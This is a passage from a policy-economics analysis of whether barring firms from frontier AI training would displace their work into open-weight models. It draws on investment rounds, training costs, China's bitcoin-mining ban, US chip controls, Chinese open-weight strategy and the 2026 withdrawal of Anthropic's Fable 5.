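Open-weight models are harder to justify as an investment, because other companies can often run a published model and charge for access to it. Investors still fund them: Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 in a round led by the chipmaker Nvidia, and a month earlier Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. Both lead investors sell equipment that the AI industry needs, so they can profit when more companies train and run models, even if the models themselves earn little.

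Demand for alternatives to Chinese models also encourages open-weight releases. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes Beam, Reflection's first open-weight model, as an option for Western companies and governments that cannot or do not want to use Chinese models. Reflection's chief executive makes the broader argument that customers can own AI only if it is open (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). Both motives exist without a bar on frontier training, but a bar could strengthen them if it left customers with fewer closed models to choose from.

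Well-known researchers can raise large sums before they have a product. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Teams leaving an excluded firm could probably raise money too, if investors thought they could build a business below the cap.

### Frontier budgets and the cost of an open-weight model

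A frontier training run costs far more than an open-weight model has needed. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure leaves out salaries, data and earlier experiments, so it greatly understates the cost of building such a model from scratch. Dividing it by the number of operations in the run still gives a rough price per operation, which the table applies to other training runs.

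| Training run | FLOP | Cost at DeepSeek-V3's price |
|---|---|---|
| Cap in MAGIC and the MIRI draft | 10^24 | $1.9 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | $5.6 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | $930 million |
| Cap in Intelsat for AGI | 10^27 | $1.9 billion |

Under the lower cap, a run of the maximum size costs about as much as a few senior engineers, so lack of money would stop almost no one from training up to the cap. A billion dollars from an excluded firm could buy only more experiments, better data and more staff. Under the higher cap, one run could use up nearly all the money that Reflection raised in 2025. A high cap would therefore free less money than a low one, but open-weight developers would have expensive runs to spend it on.

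Frontier budgets are so large that even a low displacement rate could matter. MacAskill expects that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. As an invented example, a bar might free $100 billion, with 2 percent going to open-weight development and the rest to other industries. That $2 billion would match Reflection's 2025 round and could pay for another large open-weight developer.

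### Buying a share of the project

MacAskill's project would give investors a legal way to profit from frontier training. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founding members 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing. Companies, individuals and non-founding countries could buy the remaining 23 percent.

They would buy it in stages, so that each sale could help finance the next training run. A company would receive profits in proportion to its investment but have no vote. MacAskill would let companies in to make the plan more acceptable to the private sector and to raise more capital.

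If the project had to raise $1 trillion and investors paid in proportion to their shares, selling the 23 percent would raise $230 billion. Governments could buy part of it, which would reduce the amount of private money, but the project could still absorb far more than open-weight developers have raised. An investor who mainly wanted a share of frontier profits would have less reason to back a company working below the cap.

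An excluded firm could buy shares in the project and still train open-weight models with its own engineers. Some investors might dislike owning part of an organisation in which the United States could decide most questions alone. MAGIC offers private investors no comparable stake, since member states would support the consortium and share its benefits among themselves.

### From training models to serving them

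Companies can use the same AI chips to train a model or to serve it, meaning to run the finished model to answer users' requests. Training requires very fast connections because thousands of chips constantly exchange results. The weights stay fixed when a company serves a model, so a small group of chips can hold a complete copy and answer requests on its own. An operator can therefore switch a training cluster to serving by loading finished models onto it, although some of the expensive networking may then go unused.

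All three proposals would allow chips to serve existing models. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would at first check whether chips were training new models or serving existing ones. Scher and colleagues hope that controls built into the chips will later allow more uses with fewer inspections. Serving could use most of the freed chips if demand for AI services were strong. Weak demand would lower rental prices, making other uses, including open-weight training, cheaper.

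A cloud company, rather than the excluded firm, might decide where the firm's chips go. Hausenloy and colleagues note that almost all AI companies work with cloud providers. When a firm ends its lease, the cloud company gets the chips back and can rent them to the highest bidder, which could be a bank, a drug company or an open-weight developer.

A small share of the freed chips would be enough for a lot of open-weight training. One run the size of Grok 4 uses as much computation as about 170 runs the size of DeepSeek-V3, or 500 runs at MAGIC's cap. Chips that stay in use for serving models can also help open-weight developers indirectly by lowering the price of computing, which makes it cheaper to run downloaded models and to generate text for training new ones.

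The project's plans could reverse this effect. MacAskill wants it to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It would then compete with everyone else for chips, and open-weight developers might pay more for them than they would without the bar. MAGIC would have the same legal monopoly, but it would start with models of GPT-4's size and expand slowly, which would leave many more chips for others.

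### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China's 2021 crackdown on bitcoin mining shows how the owners of a large stock of computing hardware responded when a government suddenly outlawed its use. Bitcoin miners run machines that make vast numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the first to solve it earns new coins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of it from the internet addresses of machines that connect to large mining pools, in which miners combine their work.

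The Chinese government announced the crackdown in May 2021, when the country had about 44 percent of the world's hashrate. By July the Cambridge estimate for China was zero. Between April and August the American share rose from about 17 to 35 percent and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 18 percent. Worldwide hashrate roughly halved at first but recovered by the end of the year, as miners installed machines elsewhere.

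The estimate of zero was misleading. China's share reappeared at about 22 percent in September and was 21 percent in January 2022, second only to the United States. Miners could hardly have built so much capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that many had kept working in secret, using foreign internet addresses to hide their location. If so, China's share after the ban was still almost half its earlier level, and the summer figures for other countries included some machines that had never left China.

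Unlike AI chips, mining machines have almost no other use, so their owners could only move, hide, sell or switch them off. The owner of an AI cluster could earn money legally by serving models, and so would have less reason to break the rules. Frontier training would also be harder to hide, because it needs thousands of connected chips and a large power supply in one place, whereas miners can spread their machines over many small sites.

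The Chinese case is therefore better evidence about evasion than about displacement into open-weight work. Miners continued the forbidden activity, as a company would if it trained a frontier model secretly or in a country outside the agreement. A developer that trained an open-weight model below the cap would have no reason to hide it. The false zero of July and August is still relevant, because figures on compliance and displacement from the first months of a bar could also be wrong.

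### Firms that stay together

An excluded firm that stays intact already has an experienced team, revenue and hardware contracts, so it can change direction faster than a group of former employees, who must first raise money and find chips. Ganguli's results offer some evidence that keeping teams together helps. Grants that scientists had to share with their teams raised the team leaders' output, which suggests that researchers produce more when their colleagues also have funding.

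A barred firm could begin training below the cap within weeks, possibly with methods and data it had prepared for a frontier run. In the first year of a bar, strong new models are therefore more likely to come from existing companies than from start-ups founded by their former employees. These companies also have the customers and sales staff to make money from a closed model, so they might move quickly into smaller models without publishing the weights.

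## Why a firm publishes its weights

An excluded firm that has trained a good model below the cap can sell access to it, publish its weights, or both. Publishing makes commercial sense when the gains from wider use exceed the access fees the firm loses and the legal risk it takes on. These amounts differ greatly between firms, and a bar on frontier training would change several of them.

### Lost fees and legal risk

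Most leading AI companies keep their weights private because rivals can copy a published model, adapt it or turn it into a commodity (Fortune, 2025).

A developer that publishes its weights still keeps some of its fees. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the weights later that month. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and access while other companies host the model. A licence can also protect some revenue. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026 on "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

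Legal trouble is another risk. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's model Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to listed foreign companies. Stout (2026) notes in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that a listing would not stop Americans from downloading the model. It could still hurt Moonshot, which needs advanced chips. The accusation concerned how Moonshot trained K3, so a firm that had not distilled a rival's model would run less risk.

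European law can give firms a reason to publish their weights. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

### What firms gain

Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models and also sells cloud computing. Developers who download Qwen need computers to run it and can rent them from Alibaba. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that the company benefits because open models raise demand for AI computing. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud revenue in the September 2025 quarter was 34 percent higher than a year before, and credits much of the growth to developers who built on Qwen. Demand for AI computing was rising at other cloud companies too, so it is uncertain how much Qwen contributed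 to the growth.

Access fees matter even to Alibaba, which did not publish the weights of Qwen 3 Max, one of its strongest models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Chinese media reports from January 2026 of a dispute between the company's technical team, which wanted to publish everything, and managers who cared more about revenue from access.

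Nvidia publishes models too, but it earns most of its money from chips. Its largest customers can afford to design their own chips and buy fewer from Nvidia. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* suggests that Nvidia gains when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. The Chinese search company Baidu has a similar interest. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes how Baidu published its Ernie 4.5 series after years of preferring closed models, while also investing in its own AI chip, Kunlunxin.

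The Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.ai, publishes its weights mainly to gain trust abroad. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". An API lets customers use a model that runs on the developer's servers. Customers that run published weights on their own machines do not have to send their data to China. Li added that publishing can also make a company famous and bring in paid business.

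Some firms publish their weights because they cannot serve all their users. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Chan argues that publishing the weights lets Moonshot draw on hardware that other companies have paid for, though he does not think American chip controls fully explain Chinese openness. A firm barred from frontier training would rarely have this motive, because it could serve customers with the chips it had meant to use for that training.

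Publication can also hurt competitors. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that free models of similar quality push down the prices American developers can charge. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a study of one marketplace where the shares of open and closed models moved with their relative prices and abilities, which suggests that the two compete. But damage to a rival is worth money only if the publisher can profit from it later. Stout doubts that a laboratory could give models away and later raise prices enough to recover the cost. Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that Alibaba could stop publishing once developers depended on its cloud, then charge them for access. Otherwise the benefit goes mainly to companies that sell products or services used with AI models, because cheaper models increase demand for them.

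Publishing weights may help a firm hire by improving its reputation. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has called open source more a cultural act than a commercial one and said contributing to it earns the company respect. There is evidence from DeepMind that publication rules affect recruitment, but it concerns papers rather than weights.

### The laggard account

In early 2024 Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told an interviewer that closed developers would end up with better models because they attract more talent and capital. He said that for a company with a leading model, publishing "would very likely be irrational". Companies that are behind might publish, he said, or might release a small model to stir up the market, since an unpublished model would be worth nothing to them.

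Moonshot later published the weights of its own Kimi K2. In August 2025 Yang described the decision as a mixture of belief and market strategy. He said publishing did not improve the underlying model but helped the company find customers. His example was a start-up that trains a specialised legal agent on top of K2.

Moonshot was already behind in early 2024, when it kept its models closed, so being behind cannot be the whole explanation. Competition then changed. Zhipu also kept its flagship model closed in 2024, and Li says that the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 changed the leadership's mind. Kotasthane and colleagues describe smaller Chinese start-ups that tried to charge for access until competition forced them to adapt. Once customers could download a strong model for free, a firm with a weaker closed model earned little from it, so publishing it meant losing little revenue.

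Meta has changed its policy several times. In 2023 it offered the first Llama model to approved applicants, and the weights leaked on 3 March. Meta tried to have the copies taken down, but in July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that publishing weights did not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not depend on selling access to models.

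Meta continued to publish the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but when it introduced Muse Spark in April 2026, it kept the new model's weights private. In August 2026 Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. By the time Muse Spark Open appeared in October, Meta had announced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it said matched ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Meta kept Muse Wonder closed. Its head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

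Meta's behaviour in October fits Yang's account. It published a model that it had just surpassed and kept Muse Wonder, which might compete with the leaders, closed. Its earlier decision to keep Muse Spark closed fits less well, because Meta was behind then too. A belief in openness does not explain the pattern either. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay by Zuckerberg, argues that distributing powerful AI widely protects people against concentrated power, which would be a reason to publish Muse Wonder as well.

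Even the model Meta published trailed its open competitors by some measures. Meta claimed that it rivalled and sometimes beat the leading Chinese models, according to *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). But Lambert judged it the strongest American open-weight model by some margin and still behind Chinese models from July and August, in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026).

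Lambert also said that Mistral Large 4 competed with Chinese models that were already months old. Mistral published the weights in late October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The release fits the laggard account but is only weak evidence for it, because Mistral publishes many of its models and did not have to change its policy to publish this one.

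Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026 and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. Nolan notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed. Amazon trails them, so the release fits Yang's account. But Amazon is also one of the largest sellers of cloud computing, so its motive could be the same as Alibaba's. The release alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

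Yang's account fits other firms only with adjustments. OpenAI was among the leaders in language models when it published GPT-1's code and weights, but there was hardly any market for access then, so it gave up no fees. In 2025 it published gpt-oss and kept its stronger models private, which matches Yang's remark about small models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trails the American leaders yet keeps its main models closed, whereas Alibaba publishes most of its models. ByteDance's assistant Doubao passed 100 million daily users in December 2025, so the company has a large market at home to protect.

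A firm's rank is only a rough guide to the fees it would lose by publishing its weights, because a company behind the world leader can still sell a great deal to customers who cannot or will not buy from that leader. The record supports the other half of Yang's claim more strongly. Since a market for access developed, none of these companies has published a model while it was clearly the best in the world.

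### Openness in economic models

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the choice as a two-period game. In the first period, a developer sets its fee and decides how open to make its model, and a customer company adapts that model for a product. In the second, a rival developer arrives, and the customer can stay or switch.

Openness makes the first model easier to adapt, so the customer uses it more and pays more in fees. Some of what the developer discloses also makes the rival's model easier to adapt, which encourages switching. Experience has the opposite effect, since a customer that has used one model for a while can adapt it more cheaply in future. The best strategy depends on how strong this learning is:

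- If learning is weak, the developer opens its model fully and charges a high fee until the customer leaves.
- If learning is stronger, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness, so that the customer finds it harder to switch.
- If learning is very strong, the developer lowers the fee and becomes more open again, though not fully, because the customer's experience will keep it from leaving.

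The case of weak learning resembles the laggard account. A developer that expects to lose its customers anyway has little future business to protect.

The comparison has limits. Xu and colleagues use "openness" for everything from documentation to downloadable weights, and they assume the developer collects a fee for each use however open the model is. That assumption fits a restrictive licence better than a free download, because it leaves out the main drawback of free weights, which is that other companies can run the model without paying its developer. In their analysis, a developer that never faced a rival would have no reason to restrict openness, but a real one might still do so to protect its fees.

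*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) also accounts for regulation, examining how open a general-purpose developer chooses to make a model that a specialist company adapts, under various rules on openness. The predicted choices correspond to release strategies that real developers use. Neither paper studies a market in which only a government project may build the best models.

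### Two opposite effects of the bar

The bar would leave every excluded firm behind the joint project. If the project sold access to a much better model at a low price, customers would pay little for models trained below the cap, so their developers would lose little revenue by publishing the weights. But a project designed for safety might sell very little access. The best permitted model would then lead the market, and its owner would have good reason to keep it closed.

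An invented example shows how much the choice depends on the project's sales. Suppose publishing would bring an excluded firm $1.5 billion in cloud sales and other gains, add $0.3 billion in expected legal costs, and reduce its income from access fees by 60 percent. The firm would then gain from publishing if it would otherwise earn less than $2 billion in fees.

| Situation | Access fees if closed | Fees lost by publishing | Net gain from publishing |
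|---|---|---|---|
| The project sells a better model cheaply | $1 billion | $0.6 billion | +$0.6 billion |
| The project sells little | $10 billion | $6 billion | −$4.8 billion |
| The project sells little, but a rival publishes an equal model | $1.5 billion | $0.9 billion | +$0.3 billion |

The last row assumes that the gains from publishing stay the same. They might shrink, since the second firm to publish would attract less attention than the first.

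Cheap access to the project's models under Intelsat for AGI would make publishing weights more attractive to excluded firms. But that access would be restricted, so customers who wanted something the project refused to provide, or who wanted to adapt a model freely, would still pay an excluded firm. Xu and colleagues find that a developer has more difficulty keeping customers whose experience with its model is also useful with a rival's. Similarly, excluded firms would lose access fees faster if companies could easily connect their existing software to the project's models.

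Because MAGIC would start slowly, the excluded firms' existing closed models would probably be the best on sale for some years, and the firms would have good reason to keep them closed. Any new model they trained below 10^24 FLOP would at first be much weaker than the ones they already sold, so they could publish it without losing much revenue, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Low caps therefore encourage the release of models that add little to what attackers can already download. A high cap allows more dangerous models, but these could be a firm's main product, so the firm would lose more in fees by publishing them.

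The bar could also delay releases. Meta promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 while it was the company's best model, but had a stronger one to sell by the time it published them. A firm that had reached the cap could no longer replace its best model by training a larger one. It could still develop successors through better algorithms, though probably more slowly, and if it published before the next one was ready, it would be giving away its main product. If this effect were large, some excluded firms would publish less than they would without the bar, and the displacement rate could be negative.

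Much depends on which firms are barred. If the project hired Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the excluded firms would include Meta, Amazon and Mistral, which already publish weights. If it hired only one of those three, the excluded firms would also include some that depend heavily on access fees, and these would be slower to publish. An AI company with more chips than it needed might also start renting them out, which would give it the same interest in free models that Alibaba has.

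Chinese open-weight releases affect whether American firms publish their own weights, because they lower what customers will pay for a closed model of similar quality. Kotasthane and colleagues expect China to begin limiting exports of its most capable weights around late 2028, perhaps by delaying publication for six months after a model goes on sale. Firms elsewhere could then charge more for closed models. But foreign developers who had relied on Chinese weights would need a new supplier, and a firm barred from frontier training could win them over by publishing its weights.

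The third row of the table also shows how one release can lead to others. A company that earned its money from cloud services or advertising might publish a model close to the cap even if its competitors preferred to sell access. Those competitors' fees would fall, and some would then find it profitable to publish too, as Zhipu did after R1. Many excluded firms could therefore move to open weights even if most initially wanted to keep their models closed.

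## Two recent cases of firms being cut off

Since October 2022, US export controls have limited the chips that Chinese AI companies can buy, and some of those companies have become the leading publishers of open-weight models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models for almost three weeks. Neither measure barred anyone from frontier training, but the chip controls offer some evidence about how developers respond to restrictions, and the withdrawal offers some evidence about where customers go when they lose access to a model.

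### Chip controls and Chinese open weights

The October 2022 controls covered the most powerful chips for training language models and the equipment for making advanced chips. OpenAI launched ChatGPT the following month. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe the two events as shocks to Chinese developers, who then rushed to build models of their own. The Chinese industry therefore developed under the controls, with hardly any earlier period for comparison.

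*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, counts the open models in Epoch AI's database. The cumulative number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, and the American number from 213 to 622. American developers thus added more open models (409 against 305), although nobody restricted their chips. Chinese models are used more, however. In August 2025 their total downloads passed those of American models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

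The most detailed usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of its traffic. Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2 percent of weekly traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent in some weeks a year later. They averaged 13 percent over the year, about the same as open-weight models from other countries. Traffic jumped when companies released major open models and stayed higher afterwards, which suggests that people kept using the models after trying them.

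OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, so new releases probably gain share faster there than elsewhere. Chinese models were much less popular with the general public. Luong cites a RAND study that found American models received 93 percent of visits to language-model websites in August 2025.

### Constraint or choice

Researchers disagree about how much the chip controls had to do with this. Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, call China's support for open weights "a deliberate response to constraints". DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Publishing weights helps make up for the shortage because developers around the world then improve the models. It also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to a leading model. They need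 this help because, by Liang's estimate, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

Kotasthane and colleagues, at India's Takshashila Institution, cite Luong's paper for the opposite view, that openness is a coherent doctrine rather than a second-best adaptation to the controls. Luong is more cautious and calls it "an open question" whether openness reflects preference or necessity. The paper has evidence for both. China's 2017 AI plan already encouraged open-source platforms, and in the early 2000s the government paid for a Linux system meant to replace Microsoft Windows. But Luong also describes the government as a latecomer that was short of computing power and wanted to depend less on foreign technology.

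The early policies show that Beijing favored open technology long before the chip controls, but they do not explain why companies give away models that are expensive to train. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that the 2017 plan used the phrase "open source and openness" for sharing technology in general, before today's language models existed. Xi Jinping used the same phrase in July 2026, by which time it had come to include open weights.

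Kotasthane and colleagues reject the version of the constraint explanation in which Chinese companies publish weights because they lack the chips to serve users themselves. A chip shortage ought to affect serving most, because a company can train a model on a fixed stock of chips but needs more for serving as its users increase. Yet Chinese cloud companies had spare capacity. Luong reports that data centres in some subsidised regions ran at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud business, is also the country's most prolific publisher of weights. Meta published its Llama models without facing any chip controls.

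This is a good objection to the serving explanation, though Moonshot did run out of serving capacity after it unveiled Kimi K3. Webster, too, thinks limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve users while training the next model. Spare chips in a remote data centre may be of little use to a company that suddenly needs thousands of fast ones.

The objection is weaker against the idea that openness makes up for a lack of *training* capacity. Alibaba has many chips only by Chinese standards. According to Luong, its Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about a thirtieth of what Grok 4 took. Four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud providers together spent less than $40 billion by one estimate and up to $98 billion by another. Companies with so much less to spend can save money by building on one another's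 published models. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, compares the result to a study group. But a company could use its rivals' models without publishing its own, so the savings better explain why Chinese companies benefit from openness as a group than why any one of them contributes.

Meta's example shows that a company may publish even when it faces no chip controls, but not what Chinese companies would have done without them.

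Comparing Chinese companies is more informative because they all face the same controls. ByteDance keeps its main models closed. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max and then of Qwen4-Max, its November 2026 flagship, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Zhipu and Moonshot kept their best models closed in 2024, when the controls were already more than a year old, and began publishing them only after DeepSeek released R1. The controls alone cannot explain these differences or the timing. Competition explains the timing better, and Alibaba's choices fit the laggard account.

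The controls may still have contributed indirectly through R1. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that the controls forced DeepSeek to make efficient use of Nvidia's H800, a weaker chip than the H100s that American companies could buy. DeepSeek reported that training R1 cost $294,000, not counting the earlier model it was built on. A company that can train models cheaply loses less by giving them away. In this account, the controls helped start a change that competition then spread. But DeepSeek had other reasons to be efficient, and nobody can know what it would have done with unlimited chips.

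Chinese companies were never completely cut off, either. They smuggled in American chips and used data centres abroad, according to CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington. Beijing also caused part of the shortage. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that after Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Chinese authorities discouraged their companies from buying it so that they would use domestic chips instead.

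A mix of causes best explains this record. On the related question of why Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models and wide adoption, Brookings cites both the shortage of computing power and capital and the government's priorities. The chip controls probably made publishing model weights more attractive to some Chinese companies. But how much of their open-weight work would have happened anyway is unknown, so a displacement rate can't be estimated from this case.

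### Beijing's possible limits on release

The Chinese government could end this openness by forbidding companies to publish their best models. In early July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The most restrictive option was to bar public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi praised open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control.

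Legal scholars in China had already suggested ways to do so. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, according to Cheung and Wang. Developers would register ordinary open-source technology with the government and submit frontier technology to a security assessment and export controls. In principle, they would not publish core technology that affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those that could help people make biological or chemical weapons.

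On 16 October 2026 China's government published draft export controls that would add 40 technologies to its existing catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. The prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies leading general-purpose models as another target.

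The draft would not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through an API, a website or an app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would also be exempt. The ministry promises simplified licensing for other open-source exports, which suggests a developer might need permission before first posting a restricted model's weights. Selling access would then be legally easier than publishing weights, which would give Chinese companies a new reason to keep their best models closed.

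The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. While it was pending, companies had to register certain transfers of technology abroad, but EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 still became available for download during that time. The effect of the final rules will depend on which models they cover and how readily the ministry grants licences.

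Kotasthane and colleagues had expected limits to begin only around late 2028. They reasoned that Beijing would wait until a few large companies dominated the Chinese market, foreign developers depended on Chinese cloud services, and further free releases did little more to hurt American competitors. Only the first of these changes was well under way in August 2026. The October draft came earlier than they expected, perhaps because they gave too little weight to security. The ministry said one purpose of the draft was to prevent the misuse of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Webster also considers cyberattacks a more likely reason for a clampdown than fear of political dissidents, whom the state already watches closely.

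Such limits would matter for the bar because Chinese releases make up much of the baseline of freely available models. As long as strong Chinese models are free to download, an excluded firm that publishes a similar one gives attackers little that is new. If the Chinese releases stopped, publishing the same model could add much more misuse risk. Kotasthane and colleagues are unsure how long developers elsewhere would take to fill the gap, and contrast a delay of a few months with one of 12 to 18 months. Excluded firms with spare researchers and chips could shorten that delay.

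### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and considered that bypass narrow. The department later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

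Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order taught foreign customers not to depend on American AI and pushed them towards open models. They point to three releases that followed within days. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as safe from export controls. These announcements show that developers used the order in their marketing, but not that it led to new models. Zhipu could not have trained GLM-5.2 in a few days, so the model must have been nearly finished when the order came.

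American companies were also turning to Chinese models well before June. On OpenRouter, they had sent more than 30 percent of their tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, peaking at 46 percent, according to Quartz (2026). In the first half of 2025, the figure was 4.5 percent. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that four of the six most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese by April 2026.

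*Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026), an analysis of OpenRouter traffic published on a personal website, comes closest to measuring the withdrawal's effect. It concludes that GLM-5.2 took Anthropic's customers. The table gives the weekly traffic shares it reports, with Google's for comparison. Anthropic's token counts are its share multiplied by the total traffic.

| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens | GLM-5.2's share | Google's share |
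|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 4.6 trillion | 0% | 10.5% |
| 9–15 (Fable 5 released and withdrawn) | 20.7% | 6.0 trillion | 0% | 8.7% |
| 16–22 (GLM-5.2 released) | 17.7% | 5.7 trillion | 4.7% | 7.7% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 5.6 trillion | 6.7% | 7.3% |

These figures do not support the article's conclusion. Anthropic handled more tokens in the last week of June than in the week before Fable 5 came out. Its share fell by 15 percent between the second week and the fourth, but Google's fell by 16 percent, and nobody had withdrawn Google's models. A popular new release reduces the share of every older model, so GLM-5.2 could have caused both declines even without the order.

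The days between the order and the launch of GLM-5.2 allow a slightly better test. Customers who wanted a Chinese open-weight model could already use GLM-5.1, which had been handling about 63 billion tokens a day. On the Saturday, Sunday and Monday after the order, it handled 42, 36 and 50 billion. Its traffic jumped to 231 billion on Tuesday 16 June, the day Zhipu announced GLM-5.2. The order therefore caused no visible rush to GLM-5.1 before then, though this test covers only one family of models and one working day.

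The article has no figures for the weeks after Fable 5 returned. A later comparison would be difficult anyway, because Anthropic brought the model back with a tighter weekly usage limit and different billing. Moonshot changed the market again when it unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July.

Other data are too coarse to isolate the effect of the withdrawal. Fortune (2026) reports that, among customers of the payments company Ramp that pay for AI, the share using platforms that mainly serve open-source and Chinese models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July. The increase could have come before, during or after the withdrawal. On Vercel, a platform for building web applications, daily use of GLM-5.2 grew about 27-fold in its first full week, but this growth coincided with both the withdrawal and the launch.

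There is no sound estimate of how many customers switched because of the order, but the number was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies had built anything on it, and Anthropic's older models were still available. Price is a better-documented reason for switching. An OpenRouter analyst told reporters that Chinese open-source models cost 60 to 90 percent less than the leading American ones. Lindy's chief executive said the start-up saved millions by moving all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

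### Do restricted users turn to unsupervised tools?

Gomes expects people who lose access to a model to move to unsupervised tools unless they have a supervised alternative. The June withdrawal is a weak test of this because most users had such an alternative in Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors. If few of them moved to unsupervised tools, that would be consistent with Gomes's claim.

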